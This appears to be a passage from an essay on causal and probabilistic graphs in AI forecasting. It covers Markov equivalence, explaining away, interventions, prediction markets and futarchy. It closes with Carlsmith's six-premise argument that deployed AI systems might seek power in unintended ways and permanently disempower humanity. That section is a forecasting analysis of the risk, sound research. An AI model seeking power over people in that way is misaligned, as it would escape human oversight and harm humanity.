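- **Common cause (A ← B → C).** The independence is the same. In the benchmark example, scaling is the common cause of the test result and the outcome.
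- **Common effect (A → B ← C).** Here the pattern is the opposite. A and C are independent at first, and usually become dependent for someone who learns B.

These patterns concern only which nodes hold information about which others, although their names suggest causes. A chain can also run in the other direction (A ← B ← C), which makes four possible graphs. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, use Bayes' theorem to show that the two chains and the common cause are interchangeable. Since P(A) × P(B | A) and P(B) × P(A | B) both equal P(A, B), the probabilities for either chain determine those for the other chain and for the common cause. They don't determine the probabilities for the common effect, which needs a probability of B for each combination of A and C.

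Graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same conditional independences. Frydenberg and, separately, Verma and Pearl proved a simple test for this, which *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) states in its current form: two DAGs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads. A v-structure is a common effect whose two parents have no arrow between them.

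By this test, the forecaster in the benchmark example could replace the common cause B ← C → T with the chain B → C → T and keep every forecast the same. The numbers would be P(B) = 0.5, P(C | B) = 0.8 and P(C | not B) = 0.2, with those for T unchanged. Drawing both arrows into C, as B → C ← T, would be a mistake. It would imply that the benchmark result gives someone unsure about scaling no information about transformative AI, when the result actually moves their forecast to 50% or 20%.

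A single arrow can be checked more quickly. *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (2013), which first appeared in 1995, proves that reversing one arrow gives an equivalent graph exactly when the arrow is "covered". An arrow from X to Y is covered if Y's parents are exactly X and X's parents, so neither node needs to inherit a parent from the other when the arrow is reversed. The arrow from C to B passes this check, since C has no parents and B has no other parent, but the arrow from HIV infection to the test result fails it.

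Some arrows point the same way in every equivalent graph. These include the two arrows of a v-structure and any arrow whose reversal would create a new v-structure or a loop. For example, suppose A → B ← C, and B also has an arrow to D, which is not joined to A or C. The arrow to D can't be reversed, because that would give B a new pair of unjoined parents. Verma and Pearl see this as a way to separate the features of a causal model that data can support from those that "serve merely for representational convenience". Even an arrow with a fixed direction doesn't prove causation. They describe data that seem to require an arrow from one event to an earlier one, and suggest that an unobserved common cause may be responsible.

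Dawid describes a procedure for checking a claim of independence in a graph of any size. The procedure is equivalent to the better-known method of d-separation.

1. Keep only the nodes in the question and their ancestors, the nodes from which a path along the arrows leads to them.
2. If two remaining nodes share a child but have no arrow between them, join them with a line.
3. Remove all the arrowheads.
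4. Look for a path between the two nodes of interest that avoids every node whose value one already knows. If there is none, the graph implies that they are independent.

The directions of the arrows matter only for deciding which nodes count as ancestors and, in the second step, for identifying the parents that need joining.

### Explaining away

The common effect is the pattern people find least intuitive. In a second invented example, a company's new model is far more capable than anyone expected. Such a jump can only come from a better training method (M) or a large, undisclosed increase in computing power (K), and either is enough to produce it. M and K are independent, and each has a probability of 0.2.

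The probability of a jump is one minus the probability that neither cause is present, or 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Once observers see the jump, each cause becomes much more probable:

P(M | jump) = 0.2 / 0.36 ≈ 0.56.

Then a leak reveals that the company greatly increased its computing power. That fully explains the jump, so the jump is no longer evidence of a better method, and the probability of M returns to 0.2. If the leak had shown that computing power had not increased, M would have become certain. This effect, where evidence for one cause makes another less probable, is called *explaining away*. For someone who has not heard about the jump, the leak does not change the probability of M.

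Dawid's procedure gives the same answer. If an observer doesn't know about the jump, the first step leaves only M and K, with no path between them. If the observer does know, the jump stays in the graph and the second step joins its two parents.

Explaining away can also work through several nodes. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel 2013, written in 1990) gives the example of Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may have a cold, or a cat may have set off his allergy. In the paper's model, the probability of a cold given the sneezing is 52%. Harry then notices small paw prints, which suggest a cat, and the probability of a cold, calculated from the paper's numbers, falls to about 27%. Then he hears a small dog barking next door. The dog could have made the prints, which makes a cat,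 and therefore an allergy, less likely, so the probability of a cold rises again, to 44%. The bark is evidence for a cold, although no one would draw an arrow between the two.

Two causes of one event don't always compete. Henrion and Druzdzel prove that, when the two causes are independent beforehand, explaining away occurs exactly when

P(jump | both) × P(jump | neither) < P(jump | only M) × P(jump | only K).

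With the numbers above, the left side is 1 × 0 and the right side is 1 × 1. Suppose instead that the new method works only with the extra computing power, so that the probability of a jump is 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise. The left side is then 0.09 and the right side 0.01, and the effect reverses. The jump raises the probability of M from 0.2 to about 0.39, and the leak about computing power raises it further, to about 0.69. In Henrion and Druzdzel's own example, a person who sees smoke and then finds flammable material can become more confident that there was also something to ignite it. The two arrows into the jump are the same in both versions, so a reader can't tell from the drawing whether news about one cause should raise or lower the probability of the other, which depends on the numbers.

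People tend to get this pattern wrong. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 undergraduates from an earlier experiment. Each task described two independent causes of one effect, in a story about the weather, the economy or society, and asked for a probability from 0 to 100. The paper measured explaining away as how much lower the probability of one cause is when the other cause is present than when it is absent, given that the effect is present. In the invented example of the jump, this difference is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For the students it was about 0.1. The students also let the presence of one cause change their estimate of the other when they had no information about the effect, even though the causes were described as independent. Most of the language models explained away much more strongly and treated the causes as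 independent.

The tasks gave no base rates, so there was no single correct answer, and 0.1 is not directly comparable with 0.8. Dettki and colleagues suggest that people allow for causes not mentioned in the story, which is often sensible and would weaken the effect. Still, people who ignore a missing arrow when it is described in words may well ignore it in a graph too. When several causes in a forecast share an effect, letting software update the probabilities is safer.

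### "Relevance" instead of "influence"

Dawid argues that the arrows in a DAG that represents only probabilities have "no intrinsic meaning". A → B → C, its reverse and A ← B → C are Markov equivalent, meaning that they represent the same independences, so the direction of any one arrow can't be a fact about the world. He compares arrows to the construction lines in an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the finished house. He calls the error of treating arrows as features of the system "reification", and thinks it often leads people to read causes into a graph without justification.

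The directions still matter, because reversing one of the arrows into a common effect changes which nodes are independent, and so changes the forecasts. Dawid argues that the claims belong to the graph as a whole, not to individual arrows. He also accepts that a DAG can represent causes if its maker separately defines what that means, for example through the effects of an intervention.

Ronald Howard, one of the inventors of the influence diagram, came to think that its name led people to make this mistake. According to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, he prefers "relevance" to "influence" because an arrow means that knowledge of one event is relevant to knowledge of another, not that one event influences the outcome of the other. He calls a diagram that contains only uncertainties a "relevance diagram", and one that also has decisions and values a "decision diagram". In his terms, most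 graphs in AI forecasting are relevance diagrams.

In *Speaking of Decisions* (2004), Howard proposed replacing "dependence" with "relevance" as part of a larger reform of the vocabulary of decision analysis, much of which he argued was "inaccurate, arcane, or unnecessary". *From the Editors…* (Clemen and Kleinmuntz, 2004) summarises the four commentaries that the journal printed. Smith objected that decision analysts share their vocabulary with economists, statisticians and engineers, and need to be able to talk to them. Keeney preferred to accept a client's own words and introduce precise language gradually. Kirkwood thought the drawbacks of the reform would far outweigh its benefits. Brown welcomed the attempt but criticised some of the terms.

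These objections concern the drawbacks of introducing a new vocabulary and don't address Howard's reason for avoiding "influence". Lumina, whose software MTAIR used, still calls an arrow an influence but defines it in Howard's way: A influences B if knowing A would directly affect one's belief about B. Lumina adds that an influence need not be causal or involve a flow of material, data or money.

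*Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (Schum 2013, first published in 1999) describes a chart by the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore of the evidence in a murder case, in which Oliver Hatchett was accused of poisoning Moses Young. Wigmore's arrows run from the evidence to the hypotheses, because he wanted to show the reasoning of someone weighing the case. In a causal graph the arrows would run the other way, because a poisoning produces evidence. Schum notes that relevance and causality are different concepts, and that Bayes's rule works just as well where there is no discernible causal influence.

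### Why most arrows still run from cause to effect

If direction is largely a matter of choice, a forecaster could follow Wigmore and draw arrows from what people can observe to what they want to know. Early expert systems did this. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, stored its knowledge as rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". *A Backwards View for Assessment* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2013), a paper from 1986, argues for building a model in the opposite direction, because people can usually supply probabilities most easily from cause to effect, even though they usually use the model to reason from evidence to hypothesis. Software can reverse the arrows afterwards.

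Part of their argument is that people find it easier to reason from a cause to its effects than the other way round, which Henrion and Druzdzel also observed when they asked people to think aloud. In the benchmark example, "if scaling keeps producing gains, how likely is AI to pass this test?" is a fairly natural question. "If transformative AI arrives by 2035, how likely is it that AI passed this test by 2028?" is much harder, because the answer depends on everything else that could have led to transformative AI.

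Causal arrows also tend to make the graph simpler. The University of Waterloo's *Constructing a Bayesian Network* uses the example of a burglar alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off, and two neighbours, Watson and Gibbon, who may report it. If the arrows run from causes to effects, the graph has four arrows and needs 10 probabilities. If the modeller starts with the neighbours and works back to the causes, it has six arrows and needs 13. One of the extra arrows joins the neighbours, because each one's report is evidence for the other's unless we already know whether the alarm went off. Another joins burglary and earthquake, because either could explain the alarm. *Heckerthoughts* (2023) reverses the order of five variables in a model of credit-card fraud and gets an arrow between every pair. The reversed graph can still give the right probabilities, but it no longer shows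 any of the independence the modeller assumed.

Shachter and Heckerman's third reason applies to disagreements about AI. The chance that a disease produces a given symptom is often much the same for all patients, while the chance of having the disease varies with factors such as age and occupation. With causal arrows, a doctor who turns to a new patient can keep the first probability and change only the second. If the arrows were reversed, each number would depend on both, and the doctor would have to change them all. Forecasters can differ in the same way. Suppose a sceptic accepts everything in the benchmark example except the 50% chance that scaling continues to pay off, which she puts at 20%. In the original graph she changes one number. In the equivalent chain from B to C to T she has to change three: P(B) falls from 0.50 to 0.32, P(C | B) from 0.80 to 0.50, and P(C | not B) from 0.20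 to about 0.06. The chain makes it look as if she disagrees about the test and what it shows, when she disagrees only about scaling. Her forecast for transformative AI is 20%, and a pass would raise it to 35%.

The advice has exceptions. Shachter and Heckerman mention car accidents, where doctors know the cause and have to look for hidden injuries. MTAIR also departs from the advice in places. Its arrow from the human brain to the evolutionary "hard step" runs from evidence to hypothesis, so an expert would have to judge how likely a hard step is, given what the brain looks like. With the arrow reversed, the expert would judge how likely evolution was to produce a scaled-up primate brain with and without a hard step, and would separately give a probability for the hard step itself. If the hard step has no other parents, the reversal adds no arrows, and the two versions can represent the same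 beliefs.

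## Probabilistic influence versus causation, and when the difference matters

A forecaster can sometimes reverse an arrow without changing any probability. The arrow's direction matters when someone wants to change one of the facts, because two graphs that produce identical forecasts can lead to different advice.

### Seeing a pass and forcing one

An *intervention* sets a node's value from outside, regardless of its parents' values. In Pearl's standard notation, P(T | B) is the probability of T for someone who observes that B is true, and P(T | do(B)) is the probability of T if someone makes B true.

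To calculate the second number, one needs a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Setting a node cuts the arrows into it, because its parents no longer determine its value. Its own factor therefore drops out of the factorisation, and the others stay as they were:

P(other nodes | do(xⱼ)) = product over i ≠ j of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ),

with xⱼ held at its new value wherever it appears as a parent.

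In the benchmark example, the success of scaling (C) affects both whether AI passes a test (B) and whether transformative AI arrives by 2035 (T). Someone who observes a pass raises T from 0.35 to 0.50. Now suppose that a company forces a pass by training its model on the test questions. That cuts the arrow from C to B, so C keeps its original probability of 0.5, and

P(T | do(B)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

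An outsider who doesn't know about the training will still move to 50%, and will be wrong to.

The chain B → C → T gives the same forecasts as the original graph, but it gives the wrong probability of T when a pass is forced. The chain has no arrow into B to cut, so a causal reading puts that probability at 0.50, which would be right only if passing the test made scaling work.

The critic who drew an extra arrow from B to T would get 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.18, or about 0.42, which is still well below the 0.56 that an observed pass would justify. Even 0.42 may be too high, because training on the questions may produce a passing score without producing the ability the test is meant to measure. In that case, the diagram needs separate nodes for "passes the test" and "has the ability", and forcing a pass leaves T at 0.35.

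### A law that slows AI and predicts it

In the benchmark example, an observation changes the forecast and an intervention doesn't. The two can also move the forecast in opposite directions. In another invented example, S means that AI companies are close to building transformative AI, R means that a country adopts strict regulation, and T means that transformative AI arrives by some later date. Governments are more alarmed when the companies are close, so they are more likely to regulate.

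| | Companies are close | Companies are not close |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chance of strict regulation | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Chance of T with regulation | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Chance of T without regulation | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Regulation lowers the chance of transformative AI by ten points in both columns. But someone who hears that a strict law has passed also learns something about the companies. The total chance of regulation is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.45, so the probability that the companies are close rises to 0.30 / 0.45, or about 0.67. If no law passes, it falls to 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18. Therefore

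P(T | R) = 0.67 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.10 = 0.50,

P(T | not R) = 0.18 × 0.80 + 0.82 × 0.20 = 0.31.

An intervention leaves the companies where they are, so the weights stay at 0.40 and 0.60:

P(T | do(R)) = 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.34,

P(T | do(not R)) = 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.44.

Transformative AI is 19 percentage points more likely in worlds with regulation, even though regulation itself lowers the probability by 10 points. This is because the passage of a law is also evidence about the companies, and that evidence raises the probability by 29 points.

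A forecaster could leave out S and draw a single arrow from R to T with the probabilities 0.50 and 0.31. That graph is correct for anyone who follows the news, but a legislator who read the arrow as causal would wrongly conclude that regulation speeds up AI. Putting S back corrects the error only if S is the sole common cause. If public hostility to AI both led to the law and independently drove away investors, the probabilities 0.34 and 0.44 would be wrong too, and no one could tell from the graph.

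### What a graph needs before it can guide a decision

Turning regulation into a decision node removes the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, since the legislature is choosing its vote, not forecasting it. An arrow from S to R would then mean that the legislature knows how close the companies are when it votes. But the new node doesn't correct the remaining numbers. If the analyst leaves out S and copies in 0.50 and 0.31, strict regulation will come out as the best choice for anyone who wants transformative AI sooner.

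The 1994 paper *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013) describes two ways an influence diagram can have all its probabilities right and still mislead people about what a decision affects.

A diagram can need no arrow between two variables even when one causally affects the other. Suppose a person bets on heads or tails, and a fair coin decides whether she wins. If the diagram leaves out the coin, it needs no arrow from the bet to the win, because her chance of winning is one half whichever side she picks. Yet on any given toss, changing her bet would change whether she wins.

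The other is a surplus arrow. In a simple model of health, genes affect both lung cancer and heart condition, smoking affects only the cancer, and diet affects only the heart. If the modeller leaves out the genes, lung cancer becomes evidence about the heart, and the diagram needs an arrow between them. It also needs an arrow from smoking to the heart, because smoking partly explains away the cancer, making a smoker's cancer weaker evidence of bad genes. Neither arrow is causal, since neither smoking nor lung cancer affects the heart in this model.

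Heckerman and Shachter's remedy starts by defining cause in terms of decisions. A set of variables C is the cause of x if the decision maker can change x, but not without also changing C, and no smaller set would do. What counts as a cause therefore depends on the available choices. If a person can only decide whether to smoke, her genes are not a cause of lung cancer in this sense, because her decision cannot change them. They would be if gene therapy became available.

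They then require that no decision can change a node except through the node's parents. A diagram that meets this condition has no missing arrows of the betting kind. They call such a diagram a causal influence diagram, though they use the name more loosely than Everitt and colleagues do. It can still have surplus arrows. It cannot have any if it has no redundant arrows and if, for each uncertain parent, some decision can set that parent to any value or leave it alone. Few nodes in an AI forecast have such a decision. Nobody can choose whether the companies are close, for example, although a legislature can choose a law.

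*Howard canonical form*, named after Ronald Howard, is a stricter version. It moves all the uncertainty about a decision's effects into new nodes that the decision cannot affect. Suppose the companies are known to be close. The world then belongs to one of four types, according to whether transformative AI would arrive with regulation and whether it would arrive without regulation. The type is a new uncertain node, which Heckerman and Shachter call a mechanism. Together, the type and the choice of whether to regulate fully determine the outcome.

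| Type of world | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives either way | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| It arrives only without regulation | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| It arrives only with regulation | 0 | 0.2 |
| It arrives in neither case | 0.2 | 0 |

Both versions give transformative AI a 70% chance with regulation and an 80% chance without it, so they agree on regulation's average effect. Specifying the mix of types takes three numbers, so the two in the original graph don't determine it. In general, an outcome with r possible values and q combinations of the relevant parents has r^q types, and Heckerman and Shachter admit that assessing their probabilities is usually a formidable task.

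In return, the form lets an analyst calculate the value of investigating before deciding. Before voting on a law, a legislature can study the type of world it is in, for example by finding out whether developers would move abroad, even though it cannot yet observe the law's result.

We can also use the form to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the companies were close, no law passed, and transformative AI arrived. The probability that regulation would have prevented it is 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5%, in version 1, and 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, in version 2. As Dawid points out about such questions, no data can decide between the two versions, because nobody ever sees the same case both with and without the law. The lowest and highest answers that the original probabilities allow are 12.5% and 37.5%.

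### Dawid's indicators and Pearl's objection

Dawid prefers to show in the graph itself where someone could intervene. For each variable B that someone might set, he adds a node F_B to show whether they did. F_B can take any value that B can, meaning that someone sets B to that value, or it can be "idle", meaning that nobody intervenes. He assigns no probability distribution to F_B.

In the benchmark example this gives F_B → B ← C → T. Dawid's usual procedure for checking independence now answers causal questions too. F_B and T are independent for someone who hasn't seen the result, so forcing a pass does not change T. They are dependent for someone who knows that AI passed, because F_B and C are both parents of B. The intervention explains the pass away, which is why the test loses its value as evidence when a company trains on it. In the chain F_B → B → C → T, T is independent of F_B for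 anyone who knows B, so how AI passed wouldn't matter. The two graphs imply the same independences without F_B, but different ones once it is included.

These are strong claims, and Dawid warns against adding an indicator to every node without asking whether they hold. In the regulation example, adding an indicator for R means assuming that, for a given S, a law has the same effect whether ordinary politics produced it or somebody imposed it. But a law passed in a panic may well be enforced more strictly than the same law passed in a quiet year.

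Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, regards the indicators as clutter. He used a similar device in the early 1990s and soon gave it up. His main argument is that nobody can work out what an indicator implies without already knowing which arrows are causal, and that this knowledge has to come from whoever drew the plain graph. The regulation example supports him. All three of its nodes are joined, so it implies no independences, and the graph with R → S, R → T and S → T can represent exactly the same joint distribution. We therefore cannot choose between the two graphs from probabilities alone, yet cutting the arrows into R gives 0.34 in the original and 0.50 in the alternative.

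Pearl thinks that people store causal knowledge as a sense of "who listens to whom", and that a plain graph captures this better than a list of independences. He also wants to be able to say that the moon causes tides without imagining someone moving the moon. He considers it a loss that Dawid's indicators cannot express questions about what would have happened otherwise. Dawid agrees that they can't, but replies that when a model does give a single number for such a question, the number usually depends on assumptions that no data could test.

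The two would calculate the same 0.34 from the same causal assumptions, so their dispute is mainly about where to write those assumptions down. Pearl's plain graph is enough if its maker claims that every arrow is causal, which MTAIR's makers do not. For a mixed graph like theirs, adding an indicator to each node that somebody could set, such as funding for a research programme, would show readers which questions about action the graph can answer.

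### Do conditional prediction markets measure effects?

People who want to base decisions on forecasts have argued about this distinction for over a decade, mostly in discussing prediction markets. A contract in such a market pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of 40%. A conditional market refunds everyone's money if a specified condition isn't met. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed that organisations use conditional markets to inform their decisions. He calls government by this method *futarchy*.

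In the regulation example, traders who don't know how close the companies are would pay 50 cents for a contract on transformative AI if regulation passes and 31 cents if it doesn't. A legislature that read these prices as effects would conclude that regulation makes transformative AI more likely, when in the example it makes it less likely. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) makes an early version of this objection with an invented US election, in which whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea affects both who wins and whether the US suffers a nuclear attack. The price of a contract on an attack, given one candidate's victory, is therefore a poor guide to how electing that candidate would change the risk.

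In 2022 the blogger Dynomight described this problem in a play-money prediction market (*Prediction market does not imply causation*). Traders gave a nuclear launch an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and other prices implied 5.4% if it did not. The zone itself could have led to war, and Dynomight thinks the prices probably reflected that. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to take other risks. Asking about an outcome that would occur long after the decision rules out reverse causation, but it does not rule out common causes such as the leaders' temperament.

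Hanson replied in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances* that market traders use what they know about causes, so a market differs from a crude statistical study. If traders reason about decisions as the decision maker does, they will use the same kind of probability, which he expects to be causal. Those who use a less accurate kind will lose money to the rest.

The problem with this reply is that a contract pays according to what happens, whatever theory the trader holds. If a trader knows that imposing regulation would put transformative AI at 34%, she might sell the "if regulation passes" contract at 40 cents. But the bet stands only when a law passes, and in those cases transformative AI arrives half the time, so she loses ten cents a contract on average. Traders who understand the causes perfectly will still bid the price up to 50 cents. Hanson's argument works in the case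 he begins with, where traders and the decision maker have the same information. If the traders also know how close the companies are, they learn nothing new from the vote, and the two prices differ by ten cents, the true effect of regulation.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson gives an example of the problem in which a board's private information distorts prices so much that they favour keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss. He built the example as a worst case, and after trying other correlations between the two possible share values he calls the problem "rare overall". But he tested only one family of invented distributions, which doesn't show how often real decision makers know something that traders don't, as governments with classified briefings on AI probably do. He suggests letting insiders trade, announcing exactly when the decision will happen, or letting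 the market make the decision.

### Two coins

Letting the market decide may not be enough either. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) describes two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 if it lands heads. When trading ends, the organisers flip the coin whose contract has the higher price and refund the bets on the other.

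A is the better coin, but a trader may sensibly pay more for B. If other people learn that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it, and the contract will pay. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get her money back.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, ran the experiment and arranged to reveal B's nature 24 hours before the market closed. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly pushed B to about 90%. Dynomight had correctly predicted this pattern. The 90% figure is far too high an estimate of the chance that flipping B would give heads, but the decision still turns out well. By the close everyone knows what B is, so the organisers flip B if it always lands heads and A otherwise, and they get heads about 84% of the time (0.59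 + 0.41 × 0.60).

Dynomight then devised a version in which the decision can go wrong. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal B's nature. Before either happens, B has a 50% chance of being flipped with its nature still secret and a further 0.50 × 0.59 chance of being flipped after being revealed as the winning kind. A fair price is therefore 0.59 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.59), or about 74 cents, and if the market closes before the reveal, the organisers flip the wrong coin. In this example, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one point. But under the same rules, B's price would exceed A's as long as B's chance of being the winning kind was above about 43%, so the mistake could lower the chance of heads by up to 17 points.

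In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson concedes that prices are badly biased in both versions. He attributes the bias to new information that comes out after traders set a price but before someone decides. To avoid this when nobody knows when the decision will come, he suggests holding a market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options, so that no information can arrive between the price and the decision.

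A commenter, So8res, defends the market on different grounds. A trader can treat a high price for B as evidence that others have learned something only if she didn't push the price up herself. Whoever bids B's price above A's causes the flip, and should do so only if she believes B is the better coin. Dynomight accepts this for a trader who knows she is the last to bid, but worries that everyone would then wait until the final second. In the version with a random close, no trader can know she is last.

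*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias can arise without trick coins. Suppose a government lets a market decide whether to build a bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. The bull is a waste of money, but if traders believe markets approve such things only when the economy is strong, they will take approval as a sign of a strong economy. They will then expect more prosperity with the bull than without it, and the market will approve it. The paper's mathematics shows that a link of this kind can reverse the advice, as it does in the regulation example. However, it assumes the link between approval and the economy, and doesn't show that the traders' belief would survive So8res's objection, which applies to the traders whose bids tip the decision.

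The evidence from actual markets is thin. The Manifold newsletter compares the coin experiment to gerrymandering, a real fault that careful design can limit. In a second trial it describes, a user called Tumbles committed to a secret move in each round of rock, paper, scissors, and conditional markets chose the reply. The markets won four rounds to three, about what random play would achieve.

### Leaving the decision to a die

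Randomising the decision removes the bias. In the scheme from Dynomight's 2022 post, the decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and she decides as she likes, after seeing the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and she decides by coin toss. The result of a coin toss gives no information about AI companies, so in the regulation example the prices would be the ones a legislature needs, 34 and 44 cents.

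The bets must stand only when the decision was made at random. Hanson suggests a less demanding scheme, in which a futarchy randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates for cases where a proposal is rejected. In the regulation example, it hardly helps. The price without regulation rises from 31 to 32 cents, when the true figure is 44, because most cases without a law are still ones where the legislature saw no need for one. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the random draw, and it would. If the contract paid out only after random rejections, its price would be 60 cents, against 50 cents with regulation. The difference correctly shows that regulation lowers the probability by ten points in circumstances where the legislature would want to regulate.

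*Futarchy is parasitic* makes a similar point about letting a coin settle a small share of decisions while all the bets stand. In the regulation example, the coin would have to settle about 65% of decisions before the prices came out in the right order. But the essay goes too far in claiming that prices must revert to conditional estimates whenever anyone acts on them. If bets stand only when the coin settles the decision, their value doesn't depend on what the decision maker does in other cases.

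The concern about manipulation is more serious. Suppose the bets stand 1% of the time, and otherwise the government usually picks the contractor with the higher price. A contractor who bids up its own price loses that money only if the bets stand and a coin flip picks it, which happens 0.5% of the time. It could afford to risk about 160 times the value of the contract.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, which would let chance decide only 0.1% of the time, suggests a way to preserve honest traders' incentive to correct a manipulated price. (EDT, evidential decision theory, recommends whichever action would be the best news.) An organiser who wants to offer traders $10,000 in subsidies can instead offer $10 million, payable only when chance decides, and insure against that payout for slightly over $10,000. The traders would still need enough money to place bets a thousand times larger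 than usual.

The scheme also works only for someone who controls the decision. One commenter wanted to know how likely Apple was to win if it sued him, but he could not expect Apple to decide at random whether to sue. A forecaster who wants to know how a law would affect AI development has the same problem, since few legislatures would decide at random whether to pass it.

Most conditional forecasts about AI have none of these safeguards. A typical question is whether something will happen by 2035 if a certain law passes by 2030. Forecasters answer now, and politicians decide years later with more information, which is the sequence Hanson advises against. Such forecasts are useful as evidence, but the difference between the forecast if the law passes and the forecast if it doesn't is not a reliable estimate of the law's effect.

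### A graph that does claim causes

The AI Transition Model is a map of how the arrival of advanced AI might go. Its arrows represent causal effects, labelled "strong" or "weak", so a reader can ask how changing the node at the start of an arrow would affect the node at its end. This makes the map more useful for choosing policies than one whose arrows may represent only evidence. It also makes the map easier to get wrong, because a causal arrow is wrong if two nodes are correlated only because of some other factor, while an arrow that represents evidence would still be correct.

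The difference between influence and causation also affects how the arrows should be labeled. In the regulation example, the arrow from S to T should be labeled "strong" because the companies' progress changes the probability by 60 percentage points, and the arrow from R to T should be labeled "weak" because regulation reduces it by only 10. Someone who judged the second arrow by how often regulation and transformative AI occur together would label it a moderate increase.

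Verbal labels also don't combine in any fixed way. If one node raises the probability of a second by 50 points, and the second raises that of a third by 50 points, the first raises the third by only 25 points. With three such steps, the effect falls to 12.5 points. A path of strong effects can therefore be weak overall, and without numbers a reader can't tell when it becomes weak. A network's probabilities also don't make its arrows causal, although Jackson and colleagues credit Bayesian networks with making "causal structure explicit". The network's makers have to claim that the arrows are causal and defend that claim for each one.

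### Choosing policies and following the news

People choosing a policy need causal probabilities, as do funders comparing research programmes and companies deciding whether to publish a model. They are trying to predict what their choice would change, and an estimate of that effect based on worlds where others made the same choice for their own reasons can have the wrong sign. Only the probabilities for the effects of the choice must be causal. A legislature needs them for the effects of its own law, but it can estimate how close companies are to transformative AI from any kind of evidence, including arrows that run from effects to causes.

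Someone who only wants to keep a forecast up to date can ignore causation, provided the news comes about the way the graph assumes. An investor who hears that strict regulation has passed should raise the probability of transformative AI from about 40% to 50%, even if she is certain the law will slow the companies down. If she learns that a court imposed the law for reasons unrelated to AI progress, she should instead lower the probability from about 40% to 34%.

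The same person can need both kinds of number on the same day. A legislator who doesn't know how close the companies are might vote for the law because it reduces the chance of transformative AI from 44% to 34%. If colleagues with secret briefings then pass it by a wide margin, she should expect transformative AI sooner than she did before the vote, because their support suggests that the companies are close.

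## Chains of premises: one argument encoded three ways

The simplest graph of an argument is a list of premises that must all be true for the conclusion to follow. The forecaster puts the premises in order, gives each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. This is the chain rule applied to the case in which every premise is true. It holds however strongly the premises depend on each other, although people often object that it assumes independence. The product can be wrong, however, if the forecaster uses probabilities that ignore the earlier premises.

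Suppose a disaster requires three safety measures to fail. The world is equally likely to be careless, in which case each measure independently has a 90% chance of failing, or careful, in which case each has a 10% chance. The first measure therefore has a 50% chance of failing. Its failure would be evidence that the world is careless, which raises the chance of a second failure to 82%. After two failures, the chance of a third is 89%. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36.5%. Treating the failures as unrelated and multiplying 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 gives 12.5%, about a third of the correct figure.

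### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind in AI forecasting is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. The report estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

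The argument concerns "APS" systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also have strategic awareness, a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would let them do. An AI could transform the economy without all three, so "APS" and "transformative" belong in different nodes.

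In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about the same premises. The table shows their combined answers next to the original ones. Each percentage is the probability that a premise is true if all the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
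| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
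| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

Premise 4 shows how conditioning can raise a probability. Carlsmith expects companies to see warning signs before a trillion-dollar failure and to have strong reasons to prevent one. He still gives the premise 65%, because if premises 2 and 3 are true, people are probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to use. On his numbers, the chance that the first four premises are all true is only about 14%.

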